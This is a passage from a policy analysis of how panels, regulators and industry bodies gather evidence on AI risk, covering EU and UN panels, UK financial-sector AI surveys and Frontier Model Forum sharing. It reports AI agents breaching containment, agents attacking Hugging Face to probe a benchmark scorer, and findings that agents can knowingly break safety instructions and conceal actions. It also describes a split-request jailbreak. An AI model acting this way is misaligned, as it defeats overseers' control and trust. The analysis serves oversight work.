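The panel then helped with the Commission's inquiry into recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about all instances in which models had breached containment, meaning they had escaped the restricted environment in which the developer ran them.

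At the meeting on 23 November, members heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions. They also discussed the scope of their initial work on model evaluations and the four risks in the Code of Practice. The announcement does not mention a qualified alert.

The panel's clearest contribution in its first six months was to help write another body's questions to companies. Those questions were useful because a company that has to report "serious" incidents can leave out any it considers minor, but has much less room to do so when asked about every breach of containment. The Commission has not announced what the companies answered or whether the panel will read the replies. The panel issued no alert, but this is weak evidence that it failed, because the AI Office was already pursuing the two most obvious cases.

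### What an outsider can check

Panels can find errors and omissions much more easily in some forms of company evidence than in others. The table ranks five forms from weakest to strongest, using the example of a model that might help a novice make a pathogen.

| Evidence | Example | What an outsider can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | An executive tells a hearing that the model gives novices no real help | Whether the answer fits earlier statements and holds up under questioning | Everything on which the claim rests |
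| Written self-report | The company describes how it tests for biological risk | Whether the description matches the company's other publications | Whether staff followed the procedure, and how well |
| Summary test results | A score on a biology test, with a short account of the method | Whether the score is plausible beside those of similar models | Discarded runs, the exact questions, how hard the testers tried |
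| Raw results | Every question, answer and grade, including failed runs | Whether the grades are right and the summary is fair | Tests that the company never ran or did not hand over |
| Access to the model | Outside experts run their own tests, with safeguards on and off | Most claims about the version they test | Later changes, and abilities that the testers fail to bring out |

Testimony is quick to obtain and can reveal what a company intends. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared before the UN Security Council. El Cronista reported that both backed international safeguards and acknowledged that no state or company could manage the risks alone. A panel can note these political positions but cannot test them.

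Some critics think that officials already give executives' statements too much weight. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) objected when the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated technology executives' predictions about human-level AI. More than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking her to retract them, arguing that the executives' claims were "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives". This objection is strong against forecasts that help a company raise money, but much weaker against an admission that could cost the company money or an engineer's answer to a narrow question about how a test worked.

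A summary can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a developer reports that testers never managed to get pathogen instructions out of its model. If they made 20 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 attempts, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The limit is the largest success rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen at least 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. This calculation assumes that the later attempts were as skilful as the first, which a panel can judge only by reading them.

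The attack on Hugging Face shows how raw evidence can change a diagnosis. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* described OpenAI's agents as looking for answers to their benchmark test, which is how the episode first appears. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, reported in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This matters for mitigation because locking up the answer key might stop an agent from copying it, but would do little to stop one from studying the scorer.

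Legal penalties can raise the value of a weak form of evidence. Under the AI Act, a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A written answer to such a request therefore deserves more trust than the same words in a voluntary report. The ranking also depends on the panel's time and staff. A panel with two weeks and no testers may learn more from raw results than from access to the model.

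Some evidence comes from outside the companies. El Cronista reported that experts at a conference during the UN General Assembly pointed to breaches involving AI agents in Australia's public healthcare system, which independent researchers had discovered before the technology companies did. None of the five forms would have helped a panel in that case until the developers knew of the problem.

### Self-reporting under the Hiroshima Process

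The largest international exercise in voluntary self-reporting grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. They agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for reporting on it. Companies answer a common questionnaire whose seven parts cover identifying and evaluating risks, managing those risks and protecting systems, disclosing information about models, handling incidents, labelling AI-generated content, research, and wider social benefits. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

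The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, drew on reports from 20 organisations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did Japanese groups such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, but Meta and xAI did not. The OECD found that organisations assessed risk in very different ways, and that tools for labelling AI-generated content were less mature outside some of the largest technology companies.

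The main benefit for a panel is that every company answers the same questions. If a developer reports that outside experts test its advanced models for biological risk, a panel can ask for those experts' names and results. It can check whether the next model's documentation mentions them, and ask why if it doesn't. It can also compare the answer with other developers' answers to see which practices are common and which only one company claims to follow.

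The reports cannot show whether any of these practices work. A statement that a company tests its models "regularly" could mean a week of hard effort or an afternoon of easy questions. The participants also volunteered, and companies with poor practices had good reason to stay away, so the findings probably make the industry look more careful than it is. The framework also covers fewer than 20 frontier developers, despite its 20 reports, because many participants build smaller models or mainly adapt other companies' products.

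A panel could make the same questionnaire much more useful by asking for evidence with each answer. A company that claims to use outside testers could attach their report, and one that claims to have an incident process could give the number of incidents it recorded that year. The panel would then have summary results instead of self-report for some answers, with modest extra effort. Asking for evidence might also reduce participation, since companies face no penalty for staying out.

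### Company comments on the *International AI Safety Report*

Companies can object to the contents of the *International AI Safety Report* before it is published. Its independent writers, led by its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decide which company comments to accept. For example, OpenAI can tell them that they have misread one of its tests, but it cannot require them to delete anything.

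Having developers review drafts is a good way to catch factual mistakes, because they will notice at once if a draft gets their results wrong. It works less well for filling gaps, because a reviewer can stay silent about an unpublished test that would make the report's conclusion more worrying, and the writers will not know to ask about it.

Governments also influence the *International AI Safety Report* by nominating the members of its advisory panel, which advises the chair on the content. A July 2025 list of the advisers consists mostly of officials and academics, but Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony Group, and Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of a company called LobsterTel. Company executives can therefore advise on the report even though companies are excluded from the writing team, so readers should check the adviser list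 as well as the list of reviewers.

The report lists the companies that reviewed it, but not the changes each one requested. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. If the AI report did the same, with confidential details removed, outsiders could see whether company comments mostly corrected facts or softened conclusions. This would take staff time, and some companies might write more guarded comments. It still seems worthwhile, because governments treat the report as their common scientific basis.

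The writers do not have to reach consensus on every question, which limits the pressure that any reviewer can apply. As The Irish Times noted, the 2026 edition reports that some experts consider it plausible that loss of control could lead to outcomes as extreme as human extinction, while others do not. A company that disputes a warning can ask the writers to add its view, which they can do without removing anyone else's.

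### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system cannot join. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

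These rules are looser than the EU's. They do not bar company employees, so two of the 40 members could in principle work for the same developer. "Independent" here means not taking instructions from a government or an employer, whereas the EU panel also requires independence from providers. One of the Chinese members, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business. People with such careers have technical knowledge that few academics have, but it is worth reading the members' disclosures before relying on the panel's findings.

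The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The US vote matters for evidence because most leading developers are American and the panel cannot compel any company to provide information. It must rely on published material and whatever companies choose to share.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, just over two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's findings. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief finds that stopping this incident does not assure that people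 can control more capable agents, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

The brief offers two explanations. The first is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity, which an outsider can largely check by looking at what the agents were able to reach. The second, which the panel considers graver, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Testing this properly would mean comparing versions of the model from different stages of training, and only OpenAI has those. The original test also deliberately lacked guardrails, according to Hindustan Times, which makes it harder to infer how a released model would behave. However, the panel discusses the incident alongside wider research on misaligned agents, which gives the second explanation more support than a single case could.

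Bengio, who is among the most cited researchers in the field, co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. If all three panels reach the same conclusion about loss of control, part of the reason may be that they share a leading member and read the same public sources, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

### Current knowledge or public trust

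Keeping company staff off a panel deprives it of current knowledge. Former employees only partly fill this gap, because their knowledge soon goes out of date. Brundage had been out of OpenAI for well over a year when the Commission appointed him, and in that time the company had replaced its leading models more than once. Such a panel also can't assess near misses that a developer keeps to itself. The UN panel could assess the Hugging Face attack quickly because the victim had made it public.

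Giving company staff a seat on the panel brings in some of the company's knowledge, but less than it might seem, because a serving employee usually has a duty of confidentiality and cannot discuss unreleased models without permission. The panel may therefore get a member who knows the answer to its most important question but is not free to give it. Critics can also dismiss the panel's verdict as self-interested, whatever it concludes.

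*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) suggests a way to consult companies regularly without letting them write the conclusions. Morse, Trager and Lall wrote it for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while countries were still negotiating the UN panel. They proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. It would exclude people who earn significant consulting fees from either, but allow former employees.

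An industry advisory council, separate from the committee, would include large and small developers, firms that build applications on their models, and firms that use AI. The council would meet at least three times a year and comment on the committee's draft annual report. It could also add a footnote to the report if its members agreed unanimously. Civil-society groups would have their own council with the same rights. Morse and colleagues argue that industry professionals know more than anyone about AI capabilities and risks, and may share more of what they know if they are consulted regularly.

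The footnote is useful because it lets readers see both the finding and the objection to it. But it would rarely appear if every company had to agree to it. If the report warned about one developer's model, a competitor could block the footnote by withholding its consent. It would be better to let each company add a short objection under its own name, and to publish these objections even when they contradict each other.

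The working groups below the committee are a less conspicuous part of the plan, but they carry more risk. Four groups of 15 to 20 experts would write more detailed reports, and each group could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society. Because the groups would decide by consensus, each of those people would have a veto. Morse and colleagues want the groups to include every credible position, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. The fallback in the High-Level Expert Group's rules, a majority vote with dissenters' reasons attached, would deal with it more reliably.

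The General Assembly chose a single panel with no industry council, so nobody has tried the Oxford design at the UN. A panel that has to reach a verdict should probably exclude serving company staff, as the EU does, and add an industry council for regular contact. The council would be useful for learning about trends and correcting misunderstandings. Confidential test results should go to the panel's experts through a separate, secure route.

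The idea that regular meetings would make companies more forthcoming is still a guess. An organiser could test it by recording what council members disclosed over a year and comparing that with what later came out through incident reports, regulators' inquiries and leaks.

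## Collecting evidence from firms that use AI: the case of finance

Independent panels mostly seek evidence about models, and developers hold most of it. But systemic risk in the financial sense, meaning failure that spreads between institutions, also depends on how thousands of other firms use those models. Finance is a good place to study how to collect evidence about this use, because central banks have long measured systemic risk there and already supervise many of the firms involved.

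A developer may see that its model receives a million requests a day from a bank. The bank knows whether those requests come from a tool that drafts emails or from one that blocks suspicious payments, and whether staff could take over if the model stopped answering. It also knows which other suppliers it depends on.

Banks also learn how a model performs inside their own systems. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes a review that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in September 2026. In the review, firms using advanced models for cyber defence said that the value they got depended less on the model than on the tools, data and controls around it. A regulator would therefore learn fairly little from a developer's own test results about how safely a particular bank uses the model.

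### Ten banks with the same risk

Suppose each of ten banks tells a regulator that its AI systems have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the banks use ten unrelated suppliers, their failures are independent, and the chance that six or more fail on the same day is

P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k), for k = 6 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of ten. The answer is about 2 in 10 billion. Such a day would come roughly once in 13 million years.

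Now suppose that six of the banks share one supplier and fail only when it has an outage, which happens on 1% of days. Six or more banks then fail together on 1% of days, or three to four days a year. That is about 50 million times as often as before, although every bank has truthfully given the same answer.

Adding up the banks' answers would not reveal the difference, because the average number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases. To see the overlap, the regulator has to know who supplies each bank and compare the names.

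A regulator should also ask banks to name their backup suppliers, because an outage could still stop all the banks if they share a backup. If each of the six banks had a separate backup that worked 90% of the time, the chance of an outage stopping all six would fall to 1 in 100 million. But if all six used the same backup supplier, and it could not handle the sudden extra demand, the chance would return to about 1%.

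### How one failure becomes many

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2024), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, named four weaknesses that AI could worsen: dependence on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyber risk, and errors in models. The first three can spread trouble to many firms at once.

An outage at a shared supplier is the simplest case, but a bad update can do the same damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. Errors can also spread without anything crashing. According to the October edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), members gave the example of many firms using the same AI models to help write software, which could make their programs very similar. A flaw in one firm's code might then also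 exist in the others'.

Firms with similar models may also make similar trades. For example, in August 2007, before modern AI, several hedge funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within a few days, while the wider stock market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later argued that one fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, moving prices against the others and forcing them to sell too. Language models could make this problem more widespread if many fund managers relied on the same model to interpret a central bank's announcement and it misread a sentence.

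The evidence for this second route is weaker. In the latest UK survey, fewer than 10% of respondents had given, or planned to give, AI agents tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. However, this figure covers only agents. Human traders can still follow the same bad advice, and older trading algorithms already act without human approval.

The third route is cyberattack and fraud. If criminals find a fake video that fools one identity-checking product, they can use it at every bank that bought the product, and each bank may notice only a few odd accounts. AI could also help attackers find flaws faster than banks can fix them. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, called cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. He told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that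 hits several firms at once, or technology they share (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

### The Bank of England's two groups

The Bank of England and the FCA have twice brought companies together to discuss these risks. They launched the AI Public-Private Forum in October 2020, with members from finance, technology companies and universities. Over the following year it discussed data, model risk and governance. Governance was the subject of its fourth meeting, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum*. The Forum published its final report in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Outside suppliers were a smaller concern then, accounting for 17% of AI uses in the 2022 survey of UK financial firms.

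Its successor, the AI Consortium, first met in May 2025. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium membership call for interest*, the Consortium aims to identify how financial firms use or could use AI, discuss the benefits and risks, and inform the Bank's approach to them. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, and David Geale of the FCA co-chair it.

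The June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) lists 26 members, including those who sent apologies. Nine work for banks or building societies, such as HSBC, Lloyds and JP Morgan. Others come from insurers, data companies, universities and the Alan Turing Institute. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are represented, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and consumer organisations are not. The consortium is therefore much better placed to learn how AI failures affect banks than how they affect customers.

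A&O Shearman's *BoE official launch of AI consortium* (2025) explains that the Consortium meets quarterly and that members can propose workshops on particular subjects. Under its terms of reference, members do not speak for their employers or the regulators, and the discussions do not indicate future policy. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, so readers of the minutes cannot tell whether a remark about the lack of alternative suppliers came from a bank or from Amazon, which is a supplier.

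Most of the evidence has come from four workshops. They covered concentration among AI suppliers, contagion (failure that spreads between firms), how to explain the output of generative AI, and new uses for which ordinary controls may not work.

At the February 2026 meeting, members said that suppliers often changed their models at short notice and that firms had limited control over the changes. Some also worried that using a kill switch to stop a faulty AI system could interrupt payments across the financial system, according to the February edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). A bank could easily miss this risk if it tested its kill switch without involving other firms, because much of the harm would fall on them.

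By June, the contagion workshop had separated fast failures from slow ones. A fast failure, such as an outage, can spread within minutes, and everyone notices. Slow failures come from errors that many firms share and may become visible only when someone compares the firms. The workshop suggested that supervisors ask whether the whole financial system can observe, test and contain AI behaviour, as well as whether each bank can use AI safely. Members preferred simulated crises to forecasts of specific outcomes. A simulation could include the kill switch problem if the payment companies took part along with the banks.

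In February some members questioned whether the danger was new, asking how AI-driven markets differed from the algorithmic trading that regulators already knew. Others answered that AI systems can respond differently to the same input and operate on a larger scale. The minutes record no resolution, and a simulation that included both kinds of system would be a better way to settle the question than further discussion.

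The Consortium has been more useful for deciding what to measure than for collecting the data. Its workshop on supplier concentration surveyed members' professional contacts and found few alternatives to the main suppliers of models and computing power. The minutes give no sample size, and people tend to know others at similar firms, so this is weak evidence about the whole sector. The chairs planned to publish the workshops' combined findings later in 2026 and then start a second phase.

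### The 2026 survey

A survey can put the same questions to many more firms. The Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services on 26 October 2026. The table compares its main figures with those for 2024. The 2026 figures come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), and the 2024 figures come from Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* and Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

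| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Respondents that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI from outside suppliers | A third of use cases | 39% of systems |
| Three largest cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers' share | 44% | 54% |

The growth may be smaller or larger than it looks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. Most of the detailed results come from only 105 of the 196 firms, those that completed the full survey. The results describe the firms that took part rather than the whole sector.

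Firms depended most on outside suppliers for the AI systems they considered highly important, 53% of which came from those suppliers. Many firms described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. In the ten-bank example, an untested plan is of little use because nobody knows whether the backup would work.

Firms also knew much less about AI they had bought than about AI they had built. For systems developed in-house, 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. Most relied instead on the supplier's assurances and their contract with the supplier. When a regulator asks a bank about a supplier's model, the bank may therefore repeat the supplier's own account. The bank is a better source on what it would do if the model failed.

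The market shares show that there are few suppliers, but not how much of the banks' work would stop if one failed. They are based on the number of relationships, so a bank that uses a model to summarise meetings can count as much as one that uses it to detect fraud. To estimate the damage, a regulator would need to know which supplier each bank uses for each task, and what backup it has.

Concentration is a problem outside Britain too. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found in a global survey that 76% of industry respondents and 48% of the regulators surveyed used OpenAI's models. A long outage of those models could therefore disrupt some regulators' work when banks needed them.

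### The Financial Stability Board's monitoring

To examine how national authorities monitor these dependencies, the FSB surveyed and interviewed member authorities, studied public information and consulted outside stakeholders for its October 2025 report, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). It found that authorities were still at an "early stage" of monitoring. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that dependence on suppliers and correlated markets were among the weaknesses authorities found hardest to monitor, partly because they lacked data. No single bank can see these weaknesses from its own records.

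The Financial Stability Board (2025) proposed both direct and proxy indicators. A direct indicator might be the number of banks that use one model to approve loans. A proxy might be the number of job advertisements for AI engineers, which is easier to collect but much less informative about what would happen in a crisis. The Board also examined how critical suppliers' services are, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could switch suppliers. A regulator needs all three measures because a supplier that serves every bank may pose little danger if banks use it only for minor tasks or can replace it within an hour.

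In October 2026 the FSB followed this with 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), four concern governance, including the role of the board, and eight cover managing risk from the start of an AI project until the firm retires the system. All ten banks in the example could follow this advice and still share a supplier. The practices would help with monitoring mainly if they led each bank to keep better records of where it uses AI, which regulators could then combine. The FSB cannot require this, because its decisions are not binding.

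### What pooled data can miss

Banks may not know who supplies their suppliers. Suppose the six banks in the example each name a different software company, and all six companies build on the same model. The regulator would list ten unrelated suppliers and calculate a risk of 2 in 10 billion, when the true risk was about 1%. The Consortium's concentration workshop has been working on this problem with an industry group, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group.

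The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors. These registers are better than a voluntary survey for tracing supply chains, although a bank can record only the subcontractors that its suppliers disclose.

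Firms that do not reply create a different gap. The UK survey was open to firms until 31 July 2026, and Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) encouraged all of them to complete it. Some may not have replied because they use little AI, and their absence would make the published adoption figure too high. Others may not have replied because they had poor records of the AI they use, and their absence could make the sector look better governed than it is.

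Missing replies can also hide how many firms depend on the same supplier. If two of six banks that share a supplier did not reply, the regulator would count only four as at risk from an outage. Replies from a few large firms matter most, since the ten respondents with the most AI systems reported 62% of all the highly important systems. An organiser with limited time should pursue the largest firms that have not replied before trying to raise the overall response rate.

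Surveys also go out of date. The Bank and the FCA have run theirs in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026, while a supplier can change its model several times in a year. In October 2026 the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Between surveys, such reports could reveal a weakness shared by several firms, if the firms name the model and supplier involved. They are less likely to reveal errors that build up slowly, because a firm has to recognise a failure before it can report one.

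## Sharing risk information between competing developers

Some AI developers tell each other directly what they know about attacks on their models, because no one collects and combines this knowledge the way financial regulators can with information from the banks they supervise. Direct sharing can be faster than going through a regulator, but competition law limits what competing developers may tell each other.

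### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Those six were still the only members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, described its work to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It has the US tax status of a business association, and its policy is not to lobby. Member companies fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees the executive director.

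The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names one board member from each of six companies. At least four of these board members work in policy or global affairs, including Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical newsletter article by aicentral, the companies' interests also overlap, because Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

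In *Our purpose*, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board with diverse backgrounds and perspectives, but the annual report lists only the company board. Outside experts attend some working groups but have no visible role in overseeing the Forum.

The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, when it averaged $500,000 per member. That pays for a small staff who organise meetings, draft papers and run the information-sharing channel, while much of the technical knowledge comes from the members' engineers. For example, a working group on biology helped the staff write a March 2025 paper that sorts test results into those a company should publish, those it should share only with trusted experts, and those it should keep private. An outside panel could use these categories to ask a developer which results it had classed as only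 for trusted experts.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in virology experiments. Regulators and academic researchers can use this test themselves, so they do not have to rely on a member's account of its own model.

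To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The safety requirement protects members from rivals that might misuse what they learn, but it may also exclude careless developers, who probably need the warnings most.

### The March 2025 agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

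- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. An example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, such as splitting a request for pathogen instructions into harmless-looking questions.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. For instance, a developer might describe how a criminal group tried to steal a model's parameters.
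- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer might warn that its tests found a model able to carry out a complex cyberattack without human help.

The Forum had tried simpler notifications before the agreement. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies, who could then check their own models.

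The Forum has not published a step-by-step procedure, but its descriptions suggest how a jailbreak would reach the other members now:

1. A developer finds the jailbreak and decides to share it. Nothing in the published terms obliges it to.
2. It checks that the information falls into one of the three categories and sends it through the Forum's confidential channel.
3. Safety teams at the other companies try the technique on their own models and strengthen their safeguards if it works.
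4. The recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, detecting threats and planning for incidents.

The published descriptions omit several details needed to judge how well this works. They include no deadline for sharing a discovery and no penalty for withholding it. They also omit whether recipients learn who sent an item, whether the Forum's staff can read it, and whether recipients must report what they did about it. Without a deadline, a company could fix its own model, wait three months to warn its rivals, and still comply with the agreement.

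In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In May it claimed that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

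These claims are plausible, but they come from the body that runs the scheme and include no counts or specific cases. The Forum could publish how many items members shared, how long they took to share them, and how often a recipient changed a safeguard as a result. None of these figures would help an attacker. A typical delay of three days would make the channel useful against a jailbreak spreading online, whereas after three months most of the damage might already be done.

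The Forum's newest project, a system for rating cyber jailbreaks released in November 2026, could help members decide which warnings to deal with first. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

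### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" for three activities that need different rules. The Forum separates them in its May brief, and the table adds an example in which a jailbreak gives access to dangerous biological information.

| | Voluntary sharing | Mandatory incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, often before any harm | After an event that meets a legal definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
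| Who receives the information | Other developers, and sometimes researchers or governments | A public authority | The company's own teams and anyone helping them |
| Purpose | Preventing harm elsewhere | Public oversight | Stopping the harm and recovering from it |
| Example | A developer tells rivals about the jailbreak | A developer notifies the regulator that someone used it to cause serious harm | A developer blocks the user and repairs the safeguard |

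The Forum handles only the first of these. It told a US government workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Sending a message to the Forum is therefore not a substitute for notifying a regulator.

The Forum recommends that authorities keep mandatory reporting narrow and leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels. It argues that companies will share less if each warning to a rival can trigger a legal duty to report, and that too many reports would make the serious ones harder to notice. Both effects are likely, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report. If they shared near misses only with rivals, the public authority would not learn how often a disaster had nearly happened.

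Under a better rule, sharing information would neither create nor remove a duty to report. A company would not have to file a report merely because it had warned its rivals about a jailbreak. If someone had already used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the company would still have to notify the authority.

The Forum also objects to reporting deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause of an incident. The EU's Code of Practice largely meets this objection by letting companies submit a short first report and fuller ones later.

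### Using the channel against copying

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can reproduce many of the original model's abilities at much lower cost. It is adversarial when someone does it without permission, for instance by sending millions of questions through fake accounts. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Bloomberg report as carried by Hindustan Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*).

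The companies have a commercial motive. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed source in the report. Many Chinese developers release models that anyone can download for free, and customers who use a cheap copy may stop paying for the original.

Meserole made the safety argument to Congress. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the resulting model openly, criminals can use it for cyberattacks without having to defeat any safeguards. He told the subcommittee that efforts to protect US infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation. This claim goes too far, because a water company that fixes flaws in its software is safer no matter who built the attacker's model.

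Protecting profits and stopping dangerous copies involve much of the same work, since a company needs the same account data for both. But if a copy kept all the original's safeguards, or the original had no dangerous abilities to pass on, copying would cost the developer money while adding little danger. The Forum could support the safety rationale by publishing tests that compare how often suspected copies and the originals refuse dangerous requests. Without such tests, this information sharing looks like commercial protection with a plausible safety benefit.

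The dispute has since grown. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that companies could probably stop direct attacks, but that copiers might also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Outsiders may trust a safety channel's other warnings less if it also carries information about commercial copying, so organisers should decide at the start whether to allow this.

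### What rivals may discuss

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They assess most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its harms and benefits to competition. AI companies that agree to delay new models risk appearing to have agreed to restrict output.

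The table contrasts technical information that rivals can usually share with related business information that is much riskier.

| Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak and a filter that blocks it | The date on which each company will release its repaired model |
| The technical signs of an attack | The names and spending of the customers it affected |
| A method for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack | The abilities each company is planning for its next model |
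| A finding that a training method makes models deceptive | An agreement to slow down training |

The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, comes closest to commercially sensitive information. A warning that an unreleased model can break into computer networks may help rivals prepare, but it also reveals what the sender will soon be able to sell. The sender can reduce this problem by describing the capability and the test that detected it, while leaving out the model's name, release date and training method.

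Some of the higher-risk information, such as a company's plans for computing power and training, is also valuable for assessing systemic risk. The company can give those plans separately to a regulator or an independent panel, under rules that keep them from its rivals.

### The US position in 2026

The best official guide to technical sharing is still an April 2014 policy statement from the two federal competition authorities, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement covers technical material such as the signature of a malicious program, which companies can exchange without revealing their prices, output or strategy. A warning about a jailbreak fits this reasoning well. However, as Mondaq points out, the statement does not settle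 whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

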